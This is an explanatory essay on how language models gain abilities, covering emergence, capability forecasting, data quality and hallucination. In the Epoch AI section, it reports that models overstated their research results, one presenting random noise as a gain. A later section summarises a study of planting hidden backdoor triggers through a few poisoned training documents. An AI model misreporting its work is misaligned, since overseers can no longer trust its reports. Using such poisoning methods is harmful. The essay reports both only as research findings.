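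New abilities are also harder to distinguish from greater reliability in longer tasks. If a base model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million tries. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it will complete the task 82% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but users would say that training had given it a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports something like this in agents that use search tools. The trained agents' advantage over the base model grew with the number of tries, although training had mainly made them more likely to use strategies that the base model already used sometimes.

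*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a February 2026 survey, calls the debate unresolved. The models in these experiments are small, and the training runs are short by commercial standards. The claim that training with rewards only sharpens abilities a model already has seems about right for brief training on familiar mathematics, but it has too many counterexamples to be a general rule.

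### Proofs that were in no training set

Open problems are a good test of whether models can go beyond their training data, because the data can't contain the solutions. In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several problems that had been open for decades.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could ever develop infinite speeds. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

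There is a dispute over how much people guided that work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the central idea but not the finished proof. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) covers this work, in which people and AI both played a large part.

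The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a clearer case. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of short conditions. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis held that the work must grow exponentially, by at least some fixed percentage for each extra variable. OpenAI's system found a method whose work grows more slowly than that, and the company released it on 26 October with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of the paper's method ten days earlier with no human input.

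Many results in computer science had relied on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. A model that gave back the average opinion of its training text would have repeated that assumption. This case is one of the clearest counterexamples to the claim that models can't go beyond what people have written.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problem, are different. The standard example uses two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. There is a quick way to compute the determinant of a large table, but the proofs show that no comparably quick way exists for the permanent using only additions and multiplications. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, discusses both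 proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), and both proofs have versions in Lean.

People posed the questions behind all of these results, wrote the mathematics that the models trained on, and built the programs that check proofs. A defender of the software view can fairly say that there would have been no proofs without that data. Human mathematicians also depend on earlier work, and spend years reading before they prove anything. Training data is a starting point, and these results show how far beyond it a system can get when its answers can be reliably checked.

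### A training method the models had not seen

AI has done much worse at a different kind of discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a way to improve the later stages of a language model's training. Epoch compared the results with a recent method, developed by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had finished training too early for their training data to include this method. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips but had no internet access.

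On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. However, it made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the extra time. Part of the method also seemed to come from earlier techniques that the model had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, and the gain the model reported was random noise. Both models described their results as better and more original than they were.

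Missing training data is at most part of the explanation for this result, even though the result on its own looks like support for the claim that models can't do what their data doesn't show them. Epoch AI also tried newer models that had apparently memorised the human researchers' paper, and these should have succeeded if missing data had been the whole problem. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, but it still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several experiments went badly. The models had trouble carrying out the idea as well as thinking of it.

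Feedback probably explains much of the difference from mathematics. A computer can check a step in a proof quickly and without error, so thousands of agents can try thousands of approaches. A training experiment takes hours of expensive computing, and its result varies by chance, so a useless method may look like a good one. The comparison is also a little harsh on the models, because published methods are the ones that worked, and most ideas that human researchers try in a given month fail. This was a single task, and Owen and Bye think recent models score far better on it than models from a year earlier would have.

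### The supply of text

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted in *Will we run out of data?* that AI developers would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In a revised version published in 2024, they estimated that people had produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text and that developers would have trained on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

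The date moved partly because carefully filtered web pages proved as useful as books and articles, which enlarged the stock. Developers can also use the same text more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same data were almost as good as new data, but the benefit of further passes soon faded.

The stock of training text is still finite. In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever told a machine-learning conference that "we have but one internet" and that pretraining as people knew it would end. Two years later, developers are well into the period that Villalobos and colleagues identified, and some may already have used most of the text they consider useful. Yet in 2026 the loss of OpenAI's models fell faster than before, and scores on hard tests rose steeply.

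The forecasts may prove right about text running out, but progress has so far continued, contrary to what many people concluded from them. Developers found other sources of improvement, including better selection of existing text, text written by models, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The scaling formula had also suggested that running out of text would matter less than many people expected. At 300 trillion tokens, the penalty for limited text is only about 0.04, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla, so most of the possible improvement from more text would already have been achieved.

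These substitutes work better in some subjects than in others. A developer can generate a million new algebra problems overnight and have a program mark the answers. But people still have to collect reports of how patients responded to a new drug, or record a language that has 200 speakers left, because a program can't generate real data of either kind.

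## Abilities that appear without being planned

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, only to predict text and gave it no rules for adding three-digit numbers. The smaller versions almost never got such sums right, but the version with 13 billion weights sometimes did. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of similar cases. They defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They argued that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores, because those scores were flat.

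### Sums and word meanings

One of the paper's examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion weights and about 2 × 10^22 calculations in training. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion weights and about 10^23 calculations.

Another test, Word in Context, consists of yes-or-no questions about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gets half the answers right. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even with 175 billion weights. Its developers suspected this was because it reads only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM also reads only from left to right, but it beat guessing at 540 billion weights, after about ten times as much computing as the 62-billion version. People rarely record why they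 think a model lacks an ability, but GPT-3's developers did, and greater scale turned out to be enough without the change they suggested.

Size is only part of the explanation, however. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM performed better than chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice as large, did not. They suggest that better training data may be one reason.

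### Unplanned, sudden or unforeseen

People call an ability emergent when nobody designed it, when it appears suddenly as models grow, or when nobody predicted it. An ability can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. A sudden change can be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. A language model's knowledge of trivia grows steadily with training, although nobody enters the facts one by one.

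"Not designed" is also a matter of degree. Developers who add computer code to the training text want a model that can program, but they don't design how that ability works. Nobody planned for ChatGPT's goblins or for the bad conduct that can spread from narrow training.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10.

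| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces the model's mistakes by two per answer, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9, but the first increase adds only about 3 percentage points to the score, while the second adds 32. A small test can miss the early progress completely. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will probably score zero on 100 questions, but would get about ten right on a test of 10,000.

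Many multiple-choice answers are a single token, so this formula doesn't apply to them, but their scoring can also create a jump. The model gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from zero to full credit.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion weights. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When only completely correct answers counted, arithmetic ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. The researchers then counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each of the same outputs, and by that measure the models improved steadily with size. With more test questions, even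 the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance.

The researchers also looked at emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these abilities had appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers measured how far its probabilities were from the right answer. They also produced a jump on purpose, using image networks that got steadily better at recognising handwritten digits as they grew. The networks seemed to improve suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for sets of images with no mistakes.

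This is good evidence that scoring accounts for some of the jumps. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quotes Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more cautious: it calls some of the claimed abilities mirages but states that it has not shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that people usually care about the exact answer. If a model says 15 + 23 is 37 rather than 38, giving it partial credit doesn't help anyone judge whether it can add. Wei agreed that a smoother measure would be very useful if it predicted the exact score, but had seen no substantial evidence that one did. On some tasks, smoother measures jump too. For example, when models convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the curve of their loss bends sharply at a certain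 model size.

Customers have reason to care about a jump in exact answers whatever causes it. But if the jump comes from raising *p* to the tenth power, someone tracking *p* could have predicted it. The objection therefore weakens the claims that these abilities are sudden and unpredictable, but it has no bearing on whether anyone designed them.

### Loss in place of size

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They varied model size and the amount of text, then compared each model's test scores with its loss. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

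On eight of the 12 tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. The other four were two collections of exam questions and a set of school mathematics problems in two languages. On these, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem to explain this, because the probability that models gave to the right exam answer also stayed flat until about the same point. Another smooth measure started to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that it can improve without the model getting better at the task.

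These results mean a small model trained on more text can gain an ability that earlier researchers had seen only in large ones, but they don't make new abilities much easier to predict. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this way of dividing it into tokens, and Du and colleagues found it by examining models that had already been trained. A developer whose models are all still above the threshold for some task will see only flat scores, and can't tell from them where the threshold is or whether there is one.

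### The same training with a different seed

A random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size that differed only in their seeds. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

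The share of successful runs generally rose gradually with size. But developers usually train only one model of each size, so they see only one outcome per size. Suppose the chance of success is 20% at one size, 50% at the next and 80% at the largest. The two smaller models would then fail and the largest succeed 32% of the time. That result would look like a threshold at the largest size, even though half of middle-sized models would learn the skill.

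The two groups were still visible when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error. They also appeared in a real language model with 0.5 billion weights, which the researchers partly reset and retrained with 80 different random seeds. Some runs learned to answer multiple-choice exam questions in the required format, while others scored near zero. When the researchers used the same data with a model of 1.5 billion weights, every run learned the format. Partly resetting a model only approximates training it from scratch, which would cost too much to do 80 times with a commercial model. Still, the results suggest that some jumps in ability are real, and that the size at which a particular model shows one depends partly on chance.

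### Learning from examples in the prompt

One unplanned ability that researchers have explained in unusual detail is learning a task from examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes giving the model solved examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case. A very short prompt might read "hot, cold; tall, short; early", which a model that has picked up the pattern continues with "late". The model's weights don't change, so what it learns lasts only while the examples remain in its input. Across 42 tests, performance rose faster with model size when the prompt included several examples than when it contained only an instruction.

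*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) connects this ability to a particular kind of attention head. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates the lists layer by layer. An attention head is a part of a layer that updates one token's list using the lists for earlier tokens. It scores the earlier tokens for relevance and copies information mainly from those with the highest scores.

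Suppose a story introduces a character called Varga Tulm, a name that appears nowhere in the training data, and mentions "Varga" again a page later. Treating each name as one token, two heads can together predict that "Tulm" comes next:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. The list for "Tulm" now records that "Varga" came just before it.
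2. In a later layer, an induction head working on the second "Varga" searches for an earlier token whose list records "Varga" as the one before. It finds "Tulm".
3. The induction head copies "Tulm" forward, which makes it more probable as the next token.

This method works for any repeated pair of tokens, even if the pair never appeared in training. The small network that learned to add on clock faces also applies a general method to cases that weren't in its training data.

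Copying a surname is much simpler than producing opposites. Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads also match patterns more loosely and play a major role in learning from examples generally. They acknowledge that large models are much harder to analyse, so they identified induction heads in those models by checking which heads copied repeated sequences.

Induction heads form within a short phase of training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) looked for them in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. After about 1.1 billion tokens, previous-token heads had begun to form, but the score for induction heads was only 0.02 out of 1. In the next copy Howe examined, at about 2.1 billion tokens and still within the first 1% of training, the score was 0.93. The ability can weaken later, as in one 70-million-weight model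 whose score had dropped to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that attention patterns cause such jumps. They compared ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes on a short repetition task. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all of those with 160 million or 410 million weights did. Larger models also tended to learn it earlier. Within a run, the probability of the right token rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

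The researchers then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy just after the jump and imposed them on the copy just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance without changing the earlier copy's weights. The earlier copy already had much of what the task required, but its attention was not directed at the right parts of the input. The tasks were simple and the models had fewer than a billion weights, so more complex abilities may develop differently.

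Induction heads also matter in somewhat larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched them off while models learned invented sequences of tokens from the prompt. Models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. A 3-billion-weight model got much worse but still beat chance, perhaps because it had another way to do part of the task. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. Commercial models are far larger, and it is uncertain how much of their learning from examples depends on these heads.

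The loss curve can be smooth despite sudden changes like these if there are enough of them. If a model learns 10,000 small skills, each abruptly, and each lowers the loss by 0.0001, no single one will be noticeable on the curve. Baherwani and colleagues say their findings support this explanation, which other researchers proposed earlier.

### Forecasting a single ability

Developers can forecast a model's overall loss fairly well, but its scores on particular tasks are harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that, in most cases, task scores do not follow a predictable trend.

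In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used the fact that extra training on a task can bring out an ability early. They took saved copies of a 3-billion-weight model that did little or no better than chance when only prompted, and trained them on varying numbers of examples of each task. Training on more examples made the ability appear in copies from earlier in pretraining. The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and extended it down to the handful of examples in a normal prompt to predict the loss at which a model would begin to succeed without extra training.

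Snell and colleagues could check the method against models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights because these had already passed that point. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 of the correct loss. The method could predict ahead to models trained with about four times as much computing power for exam questions and school mathematics, but only about twice as much for the other two tests. Google's step from the PaLM model with 62 billion weights to the one with 540 billion would have been too large for it.

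Snell and colleagues also forecast how large one of Meta's LLaMA 2 models would need to be to begin solving problems in APPS, a hard programming test. The existing models, the largest of which had 70 billion weights, solved almost none of them. The forecast was about 325 billion weights, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this without a larger model trained on the same data.

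*Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that predicts much further ahead by giving small models hints. A model that cannot solve a problem alone may solve it after reading half of the worked solution, and its accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. Giving a model more help has much the same effect as making it larger. The researchers therefore used small models to fit one formula to both size and help. They then set the help to zero to predict how a large model would do alone.

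In their best-known case, the researchers used models trained with at most 10^20 calculations to predict the score of one trained with 1,000 times as many. That model solved 25.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the prediction was within 3 percentage points. Ordinary extrapolation from the same small models was 13 points too low. Here the small models had help from a stronger model, which could see the solutions and influenced their choice of each token.

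The method needs worked solutions or a stronger model, so it would be hard to use on problems that nobody has solved. The cases that Van Adrichem and colleagues present in detail also leave out tasks on which every model scored zero, so they provide little evidence of how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

Howe tried to forecast when copying would develop during a single training run, using previous-token heads as an early sign. In 30 tiny models that differed only in their seeds, the sign typically appeared 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of the way through the run. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on new models, where it gave a correct range for when copying would appear in 10 out of 10 runs and then in 9 out of 10. But in an artificial language that gave models another use for previous-token heads, the rule raised a false alarm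 in all ten runs in which copying could not develop. Adding a second sign, the first slight improvement in copying itself, removed the false alarms.

The order in which abilities appear may be easier to predict than the timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. Skills appeared in a similar order in all of them, and tasks that combine several skills came after the individual skills.

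| What someone wants to forecast | What they need | How far ahead it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| When a known task will rise above chance (Snell and colleagues) | Examples of the task to train on | About 2 to 4 times the computing power |
| The score on a task that small models fail (Van Adrichem and colleagues) | Worked solutions, and a stronger model for the longest forecast | 1,000 times the computing power, in one family of models |
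| When copying will appear during a run (Howe) | Knowledge of the mechanism | About 15% of the run, in tiny models |
| An ability nobody has thought to test | No known method | Not at all |

### What each view expected

People who take the software view are right that abilities have causes in training. When Howe removed all repetition from the training text, the models never learned to copy. Neither did models with only one layer, which have no room for the two steps. Someone who understands a mechanism this well can prevent an ability by changing the data or the design. But the software view did not enable people to predict which abilities would appear. Developers in 2020 knew that web pages repeat names and phrases, but they could not tell from that alone what a model would learn from the repetition.

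The rapid-progress view has a better record on the general direction of AI. OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly to test the hypothesis that learning from examples would improve with size, and it did. Supporters of this view have been much less successful at predicting particular abilities, as the mistaken diagnosis of GPT-3's failure on Word in Context shows. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called the tasks that models still failed "prime candidates for future emergence", and they listed chess and challenging mathematics among the hardest. They also warned that some abilities might never appear. Models have since improved enormously at mathematics, but reinforcement learning contributed to that along with scale. The list also included dozens of failures and gave no dates, so it would have looked good after almost any kind of progress.

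Neither view accounts well for abilities that a model already has but nobody has noticed. In 2022 researchers found that models with about 100 billion weights did better on mathematics problems when the prompt showed them how to write out the steps, while small models did no better or got worse. Models of that size had existed since 2020, so some of them probably had this ability for two years before anyone tried it.

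## Wrong answers and the quality of the data

People who take the software view usually blame wrong answers on bad data. They are right about some failures, and the best-documented example comes from programs that analyse faces.

### Faces missing from the data

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The programs misjudged at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

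The standard test sets of the time made the problem harder to notice. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one set and 86.2% of another. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first set, so a program that misjudged 35% of them would lose only 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

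All three companies then released new versions, and Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |

Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, still misjudged 31% of darker-skinned women. Microsoft said it had added more varied photographs to its training data and improved the program itself, so the data may not explain all of its progress. Even so, this is probably the software view's clearest success. Someone who asked whose faces were in the data could have predicted a failure that rising average accuracy would have hidden, and could have suggested the remedy.

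### Choosing better text

The choice of text affects language models too. Patel and Han's estimate of the contribution of better data covered many changes at once. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of one change, filtering web pages for educational value. They had a language model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, trained a smaller program to imitate the ratings, and used it to select pages that scored at least 3. This cut a collection of 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. They trained small models of the same design on equal amounts of text from each collection. The filtered text raised scores on a broad set of exam questions from 33% to 37%, and on school science questions from 46% to 57%.

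Much of the discarded text was presumably accurate. A page of shop opening hours may contain no errors, but a model learns very little science from it. "Quality" in this experiment meant usefulness for exams. A filter that favours textbook-like pages could make a model worse at slang or jokes without affecting these scores.

Developers can also deliberately filter knowledge out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models lacked that knowledge, did about as well as before on other subjects, and resisted long attempts to restore it through further training. They could still use such information if it was in the prompt.

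### A small number of bad documents

A few bad pages among billions can matter, even though they barely change a data set's average quality. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They added documents designed to plant a hidden fault that would appear only when the input contained a particular trigger. A small and nearly constant number of documents was enough at every size, although the same number makes up a far smaller share of a larger data set.

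A likely reason is that no other text mentioned the trigger. Thousands of pages that give 1066 contradict a false date for the Battle of Hastings, but nothing in the clean text contradicts a document about something mentioned nowhere else. If so, an average is a reasonable guide to quality on subjects that many pages cover, but a poor one on rare subjects.

The finding may not fully apply to more complicated faults or to commercial models, which are much larger than 13 billion weights and go through more post-training. But it supports the parrots paper's demand that developers document what is in their data, and it counts against the hope that enough good text will offset the bad.

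### False statements from true text

Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry image implied that a model trained only on true sentences would still make things up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). In their first example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who works at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong.

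Kalai and colleagues proved that a language model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its rate of mistakes in sorting true statements from false ones. The statements to be sorted are half true and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can be used to sort them, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two acceptable replies, the right date and "I don't know". The proof accounts for this by subtracting 2/364 from the doubled sorting error rate, so a model that missorts 10% of birthday statements will give a wrong date at least 19% of the time.

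The proof also subtracts a term for poor calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because a systematic mismatch between its probabilities and the text raises the loss. The term is therefore small for a model that has only been pretrained.

A model rarely misspells a word because spelling follows patterns, so it can learn to tell correct spellings from wrong ones. But people's birthdays are arbitrary, so a model can't tell which of the 365 dates is a person's birthday if that information wasn't in its training data.

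Kalai and colleagues used a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how many birthdays are missing from a model's training text. If 20% of the birthday statements in the text concern people whose birthday appears there only once, then about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be missing from it. A pretrained model imitates confident text, so it will state a date for those people anyway and will nearly always be wrong. Its error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least about 20%.

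A model may well recall a date that appears only once in its training data. The number of such dates indicates how many others are missing from the data. Einstein's birthday appears so often that models seldom get it wrong.

The guarantee is weaker for small data sets because the full formula also subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. The guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% with 100 million examples, but only about 8% with one million.

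Kalai and colleagues also count bad data as a cause of false answers. Large collections of text contain mistakes and conspiracy theories, and pretrained models repeat some of them, though post-training reduces this. "Garbage in, garbage out" is therefore true of language models, but it explains only some of their false answers, and Chiang's comparison was a better guide.

### Tests that reward guessing

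Post-training could teach a model to admit what it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from training models this way. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On these tests, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits ignorance, just as a student gains by answering every question on a multiple-choice exam.

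They propose that tests state in their instructions how sure the model should be before it answers, and deduct points for mistakes to match. For a threshold of *t*, the penalty for each mistake is *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so at a threshold of 90% it is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. The table gives the average score for answering; "I don't know" scores zero.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty of 9 (threshold 90%) |
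|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | −4.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, even a wild guess scores better on average than leaving the question blank. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one earns 1, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to adopt such penalties, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when companies advertise their results on all the others.

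### Objections to the argument

This work does not prove that hallucination is inevitable, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. It gives the counterexample of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. Its theorem applies to well-calibrated pretrained models, and post-training can change the calibration. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but they matched less well afterwards.

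That program would be of little use to most people, and related theory suggests the difficulty is general. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes a trade-off between hallucination and variety. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or omit some valid output.

Another objection concerns the assumptions. An earlier theorem, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), proved a similar limit for a simpler setting without prompts. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the basic form of this limit weakens as the training text grows, and guarantees nothing once the text is large enough compared with the number of statements it leaves out. A further assumption about probabilities removes the problem, but that assumption then has to be justified. *Innovation* also separates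 the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from the stronger claim about how often it must do so.

Most facts are also less arbitrary than birthdays. The name of an unfamiliar company may suggest its country and business, so a model can often do better than a random guess. Birthdays are close to the worst case, so the 20% figure is not an estimate for questions in general.

The account of grading has less support than the theorem, because it rests on incentives and Kalai and colleagues ran no experiment to test it. They argue that only changing the mainstream tests can solve the problem. Those tests have changed a little. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives 5% of the weight in its main index to avoiding hallucination, and 10% to answering the same questions correctly. Yet some developers have already built models that very rarely guess, which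 suggests they did not need to wait for the tests to change.

### How often current models guess

The evidence for this comes from a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*. The original version has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 59% therefore means that the model answered wrongly on 59% of the questions it failed to get right, not that 59% of its answers were false.

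The figures below come from the firm's autumn 2026 reports, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and from its results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
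| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| LFM3-1.7B | – | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A model with more knowledge does not necessarily guess less. LFM3-1.7B is tiny by current standards and must contain far less knowledge than the others, but it seldom guesses. Claude Fable 5.2 has the most knowledge, answering 79% of questions correctly. It also has the highest net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, at 67. This implies that it got about 12% wrong, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. It would be the best choice for a pub quiz, but a nurse checking a drug dose might prefer a model that has less knowledge and declines to answer when it lacks the information.

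Data alone can't easily explain these differences. When OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 92% to 51% with only a modest gain in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Better data should mainly have produced more correct answers, so the large fall in guessing suggests that the company changed what it rewarded in post-training. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate also varied with the effort setting. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its answers were right, so models seem to contain information that could be used to train them to decline when they are likely to be wrong.

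Companies' own hallucination figures can be very different from independent ones. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI changed its figure for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on the day of the launch. Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 51%. The 2% and 51% figures could both be accurate, since a rate among all replies will be much lower than a rate among questions that the model can't answer.

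The rapid-progress view fits the results on knowledge tests. In November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best had a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later the best score was 67, on a revised set of questions from which the firm that runs the test had removed the easiest. But neither main view gives a reason to expect one leading model to guess about 15 times as often as another, so anyone choosing between models has to look at the test results.

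### Hard problems and easy questions

Models that prove new theorems still make mistakes that a child would not. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues predicted some of these mistakes from the fact that pretraining rewards probable text. When they gave GPT-4 messages in a simple letter-shifting cipher, it decoded 51% correctly if the original text was probable English, but only 13% if it was improbable. The rule is the same in both cases, so someone who thought of GPT-4 as an exact program would have expected equal scores. McCoy and colleagues also found it remarkable that a system trained to predict words could decode such ciphers at all.

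In 2024 they repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning had reduced the weakness, and o1 did much better, especially on unusual versions of common tasks. But it still did better when the right answer was probable text, and it tended to write more reasoning when the answer was improbable.

Counting letters is another example. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three, but the word has only one. The word may reach the model as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, which hides the separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from the same pretrained model, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. Its pretraining data was the same, so bad data did not cause the mistake.

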